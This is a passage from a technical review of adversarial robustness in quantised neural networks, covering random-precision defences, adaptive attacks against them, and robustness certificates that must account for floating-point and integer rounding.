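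A Lipschitz penalty can therefore improve adversarial training without rounding, which makes it more plausible that the penalty also produced most of the gain in Defensive Quantization. However, Defensive Quantization reported a small rise in clean accuracy, while Araujo and colleagues saw a clear loss, so the two penalties are not interchangeable.

Part of the improvement may come from less overfitting. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a 2020 paper on stopping adversarial training early, has 85.3% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% and 44.0%. The newer network is also wider, so early stopping does not explain the whole difference. Still, Araujo and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 epochs, and their penalty might have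 produced a smaller improvement over a baseline that stopped early.

### All three ingredients, and the best robust networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that combine rounding, a Lipschitz penalty and adversarial training are hard to find. Song and colleagues tried Defensive Quantization in 2020 and say it did worse than its published results, but they give no numbers. They also found that the penalty required too much computation for deep and wide networks, which is surprising because it should add little to the computation needed for training.

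*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies the closely related case of spiking networks, whose neurons either fire or stay silent, much like 1-bit activations. It links the networks' sensitivity to the Euclidean norm of the Jacobian and to neurons whose internal state is close to the firing threshold. These neurons resemble activations near a rounding boundary.

The most robust networks use none of these methods. The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), is a very large Wide ResNet adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It still held first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard scores slightly higher. Wu, Song and colleagues trained it for 10,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images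 (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*).

| Network | Precision | Attack at 8/255 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | Not quantised | AutoAttack | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Top RobustBench entry | Not quantised | AutoAttack | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Defensive Quantization with R+FGSM training, Lin and colleagues | 1-bit activations | PGD, 10 steps | 94.0% | 50% |
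| ResNet-20 with adversarial fine-tuning, Li and colleagues | 4 bits | PGD | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training with LipBound penalty, Araujo and colleagues | Not quantised | PGD, 200 steps | 80.8% | 45.7% |

The gap is at least 23 points, and AutoAttack would probably widen it. Most of it is unrelated to precision, since the leading networks are far larger than ResNet-20 and are trained on extra data. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on only the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%, compared with 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic. That 17-point gain is several times larger than any that rounding or a Lipschitz penalty has added to PGD training on CIFAR-10. More data and compute alone will not close the remaining gap, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits* estimates that current methods would level off near 90% even with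 unlimited compute.

RobustBench lists two compressed networks, both pruned, and labels no network as quantised. The better of the two has 57.1% robust accuracy, compared with 59.5% for an unpruned network of the same architecture trained with the adversarial method that the pruned one builds on. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for a leading network rounded to 4 bits.

Such a test would need an attack adapted to the rounding, as the second RobustBench entry illustrates. That entry is the top network with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average, which, like rounding, creates flat regions where the gradient vanishes. The modified network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack's standard version, an apparent gain of 1.6 points over the original network's 73.7%. An attack that used a surrogate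 gradient for the flat regions lowered the score to 73.1%, below the original. The gains that Li and colleagues found from rounding robust networks are about as large as that apparent gain.

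## Changing the precision at random

In Li and colleagues' experiments, rounding a robust network to one fixed precision usually changed its accuracy under attack by only a point or two. Other researchers report much larger gains from using several precisions. If a perturbation computed at 8 bits usually fails at 5 bits, an attacker who cannot predict the precision does not know which perturbation to prepare.

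### A vote between precisions

An early version of this idea, *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020), trained three networks separately and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, one network had full precision and the other two had 2-bit activations, with 4-bit weights in one and 2-bit weights in the other. Storing the two low-precision networks adds (4 + 2)/32, or about 19%, to the memory needed for the full-precision one.

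The vote raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 13.4% to 48.5%, but accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) rose only from 10.7% to 13.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 72.6%. A vote has no gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class.

A simpler attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) averages the class probabilities of all three networks and runs 100 steps of PGD on the average. It reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), less than a third of the original budget. The attack was not well matched to the vote, since fooling two of the three networks is enough.

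### Transfer between precisions

Fu and colleagues replaced the separate networks with a single set of weights that they could round to different precisions. In *Double-Win Quant* (2021), they reported that perturbations transfer poorly between roundings of the same adversarially trained network. Their *2-in-1 Accelerator* extends the work with a chip design.

A PreActResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples and 8-bit rounding, then rounded to a range of precisions. A transfer matrix gives its accuracy for each pairing of attack precision and network precision. When the two matched, low-precision networks lost noticeably more accuracy. Accuracy was higher whenever the two differed, even slightly. The average accuracy across precisions was above the 51.2% that a full-precision network kept after the same training.

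An earlier draft of *2-in-1 Accelerator* attributes this to the difference between rounding at two precisions, which the straight-through gradient does not capture. Suppose activations are rounded on the range from 0 to 6, and an attack moves one from 2.18 to 2.22. At 4 bits, there is a rounding threshold at 2.2, so the rounded value jumps from 2.0 to 2.4. At 5 bits, both values round to 2.13. The straight-through gradient is the same at both precisions.

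This can explain only part of the effect. As with a single rounding, the jumps and the erased changes tend to average out over many activations, so the attack should still transfer. The explanation also fails for fine rounding, because the steps at 12 and 16 bits are about 0.0015 and 0.0001, too small to erase a shift of 0.04. Yet when Fu and colleagues added random precision to the training, the gap between matched and mismatched attacks widened most at the higher precisions. The separate normalisation statistics used in that training are a more likely cause at those precisions.

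Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, found that the transfer of adversarial examples between networks with different weight or activation precisions depended so much on the architecture and dataset that they could give no general advice. Separate training alone did not prevent transfer, since about 90% of PGD examples transferred between full-precision ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

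### Training and inference

Fu and colleagues call their method random precision switch. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a precision at random from a set, by default 4 to 16 bits.
2. Round the weights and activations to that precision, and run seven steps of PGD against the rounded network.
3. Use the perturbed images to update the shared weights, with the same rounding in the forward pass.

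Batch normalisation keeps separate statistics for each precision, because coarse rounding changes the mean and spread of the activations. The separate statistics help clean accuracy, but they also make the versions of the network differ by more than their rounding. Fu and colleagues intended this difference, since it makes perturbations harder to transfer between versions. The method needs no more forward and backward passes than ordinary adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

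At inference, the system draws a new precision for each input and uses the matching statistics. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with PGD. The attacker also draws a precision at random from the same set.

| Attack at 8/255 | PreActResNet-18, full precision | PreActResNet-18, random precision | Wide ResNet, full precision | Wide ResNet, random precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
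| None | 82.0% | 82.2% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% | 54.6% | 66.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 57.9% | 71.4% | 62.1% | 72.1% |
| Bandits | 59.8% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 54.6% | 51.7% | 58.5% |

On ImageNet, random precision raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 32.8% to 42.9%, and its clean accuracy from 60.2% to 64.6%. These results used perturbations of up to 4/255 and a form of adversarial training that takes less compute.

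These gains are far larger than those from fixed rounding, but the attacker in these tests has to guess the precision. If the set contains every whole number from 4 to 16, a guess is right one time in 13. The earlier draft reports that a wider range of precisions gave more robustness, and attributes this to the lower chance of a correct guess.

Bandits is a query attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Fu and colleagues cite its failure as evidence against gradient masking. But if the precision changes between queries, the outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, which makes the estimate unreliable. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered PreActResNet-18's accuracy under Bandits by 13.7 points at full precision but only 1.2 points with random precision. An attack that barely improves with a larger budget is one of the usual signs of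 gradient masking.

### An attacker who knows the set

An attacker who knows the possible precisions does not have to guess. With K equally likely precisions, the attacker can look for one perturbation that raises the average loss:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/K) · Σ_q L_q(x + δ, y)

Here L_q is the loss of the network rounded to q bits. Suppose there are four precisions and two candidate perturbations, with the margins below. The margin is measured for the correct class rather than the predicted one, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.

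| Perturbation | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 12 bits | Average margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, computed at 8 bits | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 25% |
| B, computed for all four | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 75% |

Perturbation B fails only if the system draws 4 bits, so it succeeds 75% of the time. If an attacker can submit the same image five times, with an independent draw each time, the probability of at least one success is 76% for A and 99.9% for B.

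Perturbation A has the lower average margin, although it succeeds less often. An attack that minimises the average margin would therefore wrongly choose A, because a single precision dominates the average. Ravikumar and colleagues observed a similar problem in attacks on ensembles and called it gradient domination. They take the sign of each network's gradient before averaging, so that every network has the same weight. This raised the attack's success rate by a factor of up to 1.56 at a budget of 0.01, though the simpler attacks did nearly as well at about 0.03.

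Fu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the whole set of precisions. Their attack, E-PGD, computes perturbations on the network's output averaged over all of them. It lowered PreActResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.2% to 60.1%, which reduces the gain over full precision from 14 points to 9. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the attack was 37.6%, compared with 28.0% at full precision. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference.

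This is much better than EMPIR's result, but E-PGD was not the strongest attack in the study. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.6%, even though Fu and colleagues describe their standard attacker as drawing precisions at random. Some of its extra successes may be luck, because AutoAttack tries several attacks in turn and a random network draws a new precision for each. The 7-point gain under AutoAttack is still a more cautious estimate than 14 or 9 points. A better test would run AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the average over all precisions, then measure accuracy over many new draws.

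Changing the precision at random can help only to the extent that no single perturbation works at most precisions. One perturbation cannot do better on average than perturbations tailored to each precision, so the random network is at least as robust as the average of its fixed versions, though it may be less robust than the best of them.

### The accelerator

Few chips can switch freely between precisions. Bit Fusion, an earlier design, supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so it has to run a 5-bit network at 8 bits. Another design, Stripes, processes numbers bit by bit and can handle any precision, but is slower than Bit Fusion at low precision.

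The 2-in-1 accelerator combines the two approaches. Each small multiplier handles numbers of up to 4 bits serially, and four of them together can multiply 8-bit numbers. The chip also adds partial results of the same magnitude before shifting them into place. As a result, shifting and adding take up 39.7% of each arithmetic unit's area, compared with 67.0% in Bit Fusion.

In simulations based on synthesised circuits, the design did 1.4 to 2.9 times as much work per second as Bit Fusion and 1.2 to 4.6 times as much as Stripes. Its energy efficiency was up to 7.6 times that of Bit Fusion. These comparisons use the same precision on each chip, so they measure the benefit of the circuit design. Random precision needs more computation than a fixed 4-bit network, because draws from 4 to 16 bits average 10 bits. Fu and colleagues suggest narrowing the range, or fixing the precision at 4 bits, when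 the battery is low or attacks are unlikely.

The largest figure is a 36.5-fold increase in throughput over DNNGuard, an accelerator that runs a second network to detect adversarial examples. This was for AlexNet with precisions from 4 to 8 bits. For ResNet-50 with 4 to 16 bits, the increase was 6.4-fold.

### Random precision against image patches

A patch attack replaces a small region of the image with a conspicuous pattern, so it can change individual pixels by a large amount. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) computed patches on full-precision networks and applied them to quantised ones. On a 2-bit VGG-16, the success rate fell from 87% to 77% for one type of patch and from 96% to 49% for another. Their claim that patches keep a success rate above 70% even at 2 bits is therefore true only for some attacks.

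Their defence, QADT-R, randomly picks a bit-width of 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 at every training step and generates patches against the rounded network. It also adds noise to the training gradients, which they say makes patches harder to optimise. But the finished network doesn't contain this noise, so an attacker can compute its gradients as usual.

Patch attacks on a 4-bit CIFAR-10 network succeeded 20.5% of the time with QADT-R, 43.2% with ordinary adversarial training on patches and 77.2% with Double-Win Quant, which was designed for pixel perturbations. Clean accuracy was 77.2%, about 3 points below a quantised network trained without a defence.

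Random bit-widths contributed only part of this gain. In an ablation at 4 bits, removing them raised the attack's success rate from 29.5% to 34.8%, while removing the step that generates patches on rounded networks raised it to 38.2%. The results are also inconsistent. The attack's success rate against the full defence is 20.5% in the main comparison but 29.5% in the ablation, and lower precision reduces the attack's success in the main comparison but increases it in the ablation.

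QADT-R does not change the precision at inference, so an attacker who knows the deployed precision can target it directly. The main experiments do not include an attack averaged over bit-widths, and it is unknown how much robustness would remain under such an attack.

### Random number formats in speech recognition

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to speech recognition without retraining. The system randomly picks one of three floating-point formats for each recording: 32-bit (FP32), the older 16-bit format FP16, or bfloat16. The attacker adds quiet noise to try to make the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice.

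They attacked 100 English recordings with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows how often the attack failed to produce the exact target sentence when they trained and attacked each system in FP32.

| System | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in bfloat16 | Random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0% | 28% | 83% | 39% |
| Seq2seq | 0% | 48% | 77% | 41% |
| Transformer | 0% | 35% | 57% | 31% |
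| Whisper | 0% | 72% | 61% | 44% |

An attack counts as a failure here if even one word is wrong. When the CTC system used a random format, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was only 11%, so the system still transcribed most of the attacker's words. Changing the format usually had little effect on ordinary recordings. One exception was a seq2seq system trained in FP16, where switching to bfloat16 raised the share of sentences with an error from 32% to 59%.

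Such small rounding differences can defeat the attack because it minimises the added noise and may stop just after reaching the target. Ravikumar and colleagues found that such perturbations are fragile in image classifiers. Only 4% of Carlini-Wagner examples transferred between separately trained ResNet-18 networks when the attack barely crossed the class boundary, compared with 83% when it went well past the boundary. The stronger perturbations were more than five times as long.

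Pizarro and colleagues then averaged the attacker's loss over all three formats. The attack produced the exact target sentence every time, so random precision gave no protection. It added only slightly more noise, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 19.0 to 18.0 decibels on a German CTC system.

They also tried to detect attacks by comparing the transcriptions in the three formats, but the averaged attack reduced this detector to chance. A detector based on the system's uncertainty in all three formats did no better, but evading it took much more noise. On the same German system, the signal-to-noise ratio fell to −0.5 decibels, so the noise was about as loud as the speech.

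## Guarantees that survive rounding

Every robust accuracy reported so far was measured against a particular attack, so a stronger attack could lower it. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget, provided that the proof applies to the network that actually runs. Most proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but all deployed networks use finite precision.

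### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores before the softmax, with Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm. If the network predicts class y and j is any other class, the gap between their scores is

F_y(x) − F_j(x) = v · F(x)

where v has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change in the scores alters the gap by at most √2 times the length of that change. A perturbation of length ε changes the scores by at most Lε, so it reduces the gap by at most √2 · L · ε. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

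ε < margin / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives this bound and notes that the softmax can be ignored. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest by the same amount. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which √2 becomes 2 for perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, with L measured in the same norm.

A common Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 certificates is 36/255, or about 0.141. Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers guarantee L = 1, so a certificate at this budget needs a margin above 0.20. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this budget changes each by only 0.65 of a brightness level, so the certificate is far weaker than a guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

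Using the final layer's weights gives a tighter certificate. Let w_y and w_j be the final layer's weight rows for the two classes, and K the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. The gap then changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · K · ε, which is small if the two rows are similar.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

The derivation fails for a network that rounds its activations, because such a network has no finite Lipschitz constant. A proof can still use the exact network's constant if it also bounds the distance between the exact scores F and the computed scores F̂.

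Suppose this distance is at most ρ for every input within the budget. Starting from the computed gap at the original image x, the proof takes three steps:

1. Replacing the computed scores at x with the exact ones reduces the gap by at most √2 · ρ.
2. Moving from x to the perturbed image reduces the exact gap by at most √2 · L · ε.
3. Replacing the exact scores at the perturbed image with the computed ones reduces the gap by at most √2 · ρ again.

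The prediction is therefore safe if

computed margin > √2 · L · ε + 2√2 · ρ

In a network of ten 1-Lipschitz layers, each with 10,000 activations rounded in steps of 1/255, rounding moves each activation by at most 1/510 and each layer's output by at most √10,000 / 510, or about 0.196. Later layers do not amplify this error, so ρ = 1.96 for the ten layers. At a budget of 36/255, the required margin rises from 0.20 to about 5.7. Without rounding, a margin of 5.7 would certify a radius of about 4.1, nearly 29 times the budget.

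The table repeats the calculation for other precisions, assuming that activations lie between 0 and 1.

| Activation precision | Largest shift in the scores, ρ | Margin needed at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.20 |
| 16 bits | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 12 bits | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 8 bits | 1.96 | 5.7 |
| 4 bits | 33 | 94 |

At 16 bits the allowance for rounding is minor, but at 4 bits it makes the certificate useless.

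This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every rounding error has the maximum size and pushes the scores in the most harmful direction. If the errors at 8 bits were independent and uniformly distributed, they would typically shift the gap between two scores by 0.005 or less, compared with 2.8 in the worst case. But the errors depend on the input, which the attacker chooses, so a proof cannot rely on them being random.

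### Errors in the certifier itself

A certifier also computes with rounded numbers, so the radius it reports may be slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) exploited this by searching for adversarial examples just inside the reported radius. The attack moved each input towards the nearest decision boundary, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. It succeeded on up to 15% of inputs for a neural network trained on MNIST and on more than half for random linear classifiers.

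These success rates include perturbations that fit within the radius only because the computer also rounded their length. When Jin and colleagues used a safe upper bound on the length, the rates were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

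Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier published by Leino and colleagues. They repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary MNIST network's second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel out, but a bug made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

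Their own certifier computes with exact fractions and bounds spectral norms by Gram iteration. They also proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. However, the proof assumes that the neural network itself computes with exact real numbers.

### False certificates in floating point

Toby Murray, a co-author of that certifier, tested this assumption in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate the effect of a perturbation, so they might leave enough margin to cover rounding errors.

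Murray first looked for any false certificate at all. Starting from a test image, the search used DeepFool to cross the decision boundary, then moved back towards the image until it found two nearly identical inputs with different predictions. The certifier had declared one of each pair robust at a radius that included the other. The radii depended on the number format:

| Format used to run the network | Radii of the false certificates |
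|---|---|
| float64 | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter in practice. The largest float16 radius is about 6% of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Murray then attacked certified test images at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. PGD found no false certificates for ordinary float32 networks. This does not prove that none exist, but rounding errors in these networks were tiny compared with the slack in most certificates.

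An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the scores and does not change the Lipschitz constants. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so an activation of 0.30 becomes 0.3125 after the constant is added and removed. The sums in the output layer introduce further errors.

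The alteration lowered the network's accuracy on test images from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 images, but for 24 of these Murray found another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

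### A sound check and its cost

Murray's solution follows the same reasoning as the certificate with ρ, but calculates the rounding error for each network and input. Let D_ℓ be a bound on the difference between the exact and computed activations after layer ℓ. Apart from small terms for biases and for numbers very close to zero, it grows as

D_ℓ ≈ ‖W_ℓ‖₂ · D_(ℓ−1) + κ · ‖ |W_ℓ| ‖₂ · r_(ℓ−1)

The first term carries errors from earlier layers through the weights. The second adds the layer's own rounding errors. Here |W_ℓ| contains the absolute values of the weights, and r_(ℓ−1) bounds the length of the layer's input. For a layer with n inputs, κ is about (n + 1)u, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. In float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, so κ is about 0.0002 for 3,072 inputs. In float16, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n × u is 1.5 for the same layer, so the error bound can exceed the signal.

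The check uses this formula to bound the error at the test image and for the worst point within the budget, then subtracts both bounds from the margin. It also confirms that no number can become too large for the format. An optional second pass in float64 tightens the result by measuring the rounding error at the test image and the lengths of the activations.

The table gives certified robust accuracy for float32 networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 numerical features, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

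| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact arithmetic assumed | Sound check | Sound check with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

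The check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks at the standard radii. Ordinary networks lost at most 3.6 points, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was 19 points. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the perturbation budget, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network and lost less than a point, so network size does not explain the difference. Measuring in float64 recovered more than half of the CIFAR-10 loss.

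Computing the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Checking each image then took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the network and the mode. Murray compared the check with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% when float32 rounding was included, even though Murray had modified it to count less rounding than occurs. ERAN also certified a smaller set of perturbations, an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the Euclidean ball.

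Neither tool certified any images at float16. The bound assumes that sums also accumulate in float16, whereas many accelerators multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. Murray suggests modelling this behaviour to make certificates possible at low precision. The current software handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Most Lipschitz certificates, including those for the billion-parameter LipNeXt networks, still assume exact arithmetic.

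A certificate can also fail if the deployed network uses a different format from the one the verifier assumed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. Its output is 0 in float32, where the 1 is lost to rounding, and 1 in float64. Using this neuron as a switch, they made an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy in one format and 0.11% in the other. All the verifiers they tested, including parts of ERAN, failed to detect the switch.

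Even the order of addition can change a network's output. One network built by Szász and colleagues had 0.11% accuracy on a graphics processor when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The verifiers caught that switch, but they all missed a harder version. Murray's error bound holds for any order of addition, as long as the format is known. Integer addition avoids the problem because the order does not affect the result unless a number overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, as a promising alternative for this kind of verification.

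### Interval bounds for integer networks

For integer networks, a proof can include the rounding directly instead of bounding its distance from an exact network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, do this by tracking the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron has inputs 10 and 20, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 25, and the attacker can change each input by 1. The calculation has four steps:

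1. Write each input as a centre and a radius: 10 ± 1 and 20 ± 1.
2. Apply the weights to the centres, which gives 3 · 10 − 2 · 20 + 25 = 15. Apply their absolute values to the radii, which gives 3 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 5. The sum therefore lies between 10 and 20.
3. Rescale both ends and round them down. Dividing by 4 gives 2.5 and 5, which become 2 and 5.
4. Clip both ends to the available range, which is 0 to 255 for 8-bit activations. Here they stay at 2 and 5.

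The neuron outputs 3 on the original input, and no permitted attack can move its output outside the range from 2 to 5. The method does not need a Lipschitz constant because rounding down and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers. Applying both operations to the ends of the original interval therefore gives the ends of the new one.

In the same example, dividing by 32 instead of 4 before rounding turns both ends of the interval into 0, which proves that rounding erases the perturbation. Dividing by 16 turns them into 0 and 1. Each step now represents 16 original units, so the interval has grown from 10 units to 16.

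After the last layer, the prediction is certified if the lower bound of the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound of every other class's score. Training penalises cases where another class's upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound, and uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. The attack budget starts at zero and grows during training.

Interval bounds can be loose because they don't account for relationships between neurons. If two neurons always have the same value and each lies between 2 and 5, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −3 to 3. Lechner and colleagues therefore add a search. When the bounds fail to certify a box of inputs, the verifier runs PGD inside it. If PGD finds no adversarial example, the verifier splits the box along its widest side and tests both halves.

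An integer network has finitely many inputs within any budget, so this process eventually finds either a proof or an adversarial example. In practice it may take far too long. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by −1, 0 or 1 gives about 10³⁷⁴ possible inputs, and Lechner and colleagues stopped the search after 20 seconds per image.

One study trained 8-bit networks and certified them at ℓ∞ budgets of 1 and 4 input steps. An earlier verifier based on logical constraints had certified 53% of MNIST images and 36% of Fashion-MNIST images at a budget of 4, but on different networks.

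| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, budget 1 | Certified, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weaker weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from training. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 4, splitting the boxes reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.2% to 18.5%.

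On CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues could get reasonable clean accuracy or certified robustness, but not both. They traced this to clipping. When they trained with wide intervals, many bounds reached the lowest or highest representable value, where the derivative is zero, so the weights received no useful gradient. The same neurons stayed within range on ordinary inputs. Larger networks trained the same way also had no certified robustness.

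Lower precision would probably make training even harder, though Lechner and colleagues tested only 8 bits. With fewer levels, a quantiser must either cover a narrower range, which causes more clipping, or use larger steps, which can widen the intervals. At 1 bit, each activation's interval contains either one value or both possible values, so the bounds cannot represent a small change.

### Certified networks that tolerate rounding

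Training for certified robustness at full precision does not ensure that certificates survive rounding. Xu and Singh compared three training methods in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025). SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial example and does not account for rounding. CACTUS, their method, adds a search for the most harmful small change to the weights, because rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantisation step. QA-IBP is their reproduction of Lechner and colleagues' interval training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

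| Training | Before rounding | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 45.4% / 12.1% | 42.2% / 1.1% |
| QA-IBP | 36.8% / 22.5% | Not tested | 32.6% / 20.8% |
| CACTUS | 51.3% / 32.7% | 48.2% / 31.9% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

SABR lost almost all its certificates at 8 bits, while CACTUS kept most of its own. In principle, training against the worst weight change within a chosen limit covers every rounding within that limit, but the search used in training only approximates that change. A separate verifier produces the certificates after training.

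SABR lost 7 points of clean accuracy with 16-bit numbers, which usually have little effect on accuracy, so the conversion may have been unusually crude. Xu and Singh used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which according to Murray assumes exact arithmetic, so their 8-bit certificates may cover the rounded weights but not the rounding of activations during execution. If so, the certificates are weaker than the guarantees Lechner and colleagues obtained for the full integer calculation.

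The reproduction of QA-IBP did much better than the original on CIFAR-10, with 64.5% clean and 56.9% certified accuracy at 8 bits and a budget of 2/255. Lechner and colleagues' poor results may therefore be partly due to their network or training recipe, although the two verifiers may not have checked the same calculation.

### Integer-only randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates without any bounds on the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the certified Euclidean radius is

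R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from finding the classifier that a given perturbation would harm most. This classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length R lowers its probability of choosing the winning class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which stays above one half until R reaches the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that radius is about 0.58.

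The proof applies to any base classifier, however abruptly its output jumps, so rounding inside the network does not weaken it. But the usual method generates noise with floating-point arithmetic, which some small devices lack. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) use discrete Gaussian noise instead. This noise takes values only on the input grid, and a shift of k has probability proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²). A stored table replaces the calculation of Φ⁻¹, so the whole procedure can run on integers. The guarantee covers only perturbations that stay on the grid, which is enough for a device that accepts only integer inputs.

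Their proof treats noise on a grid as if it had the same distribution in every direction, an approximation they do not mention. Continuous Gaussian noise does have this symmetry, which is why a single formula covers all perturbations of the same length. At σ = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, the error should be tiny, but a strict guarantee would have to bound it.

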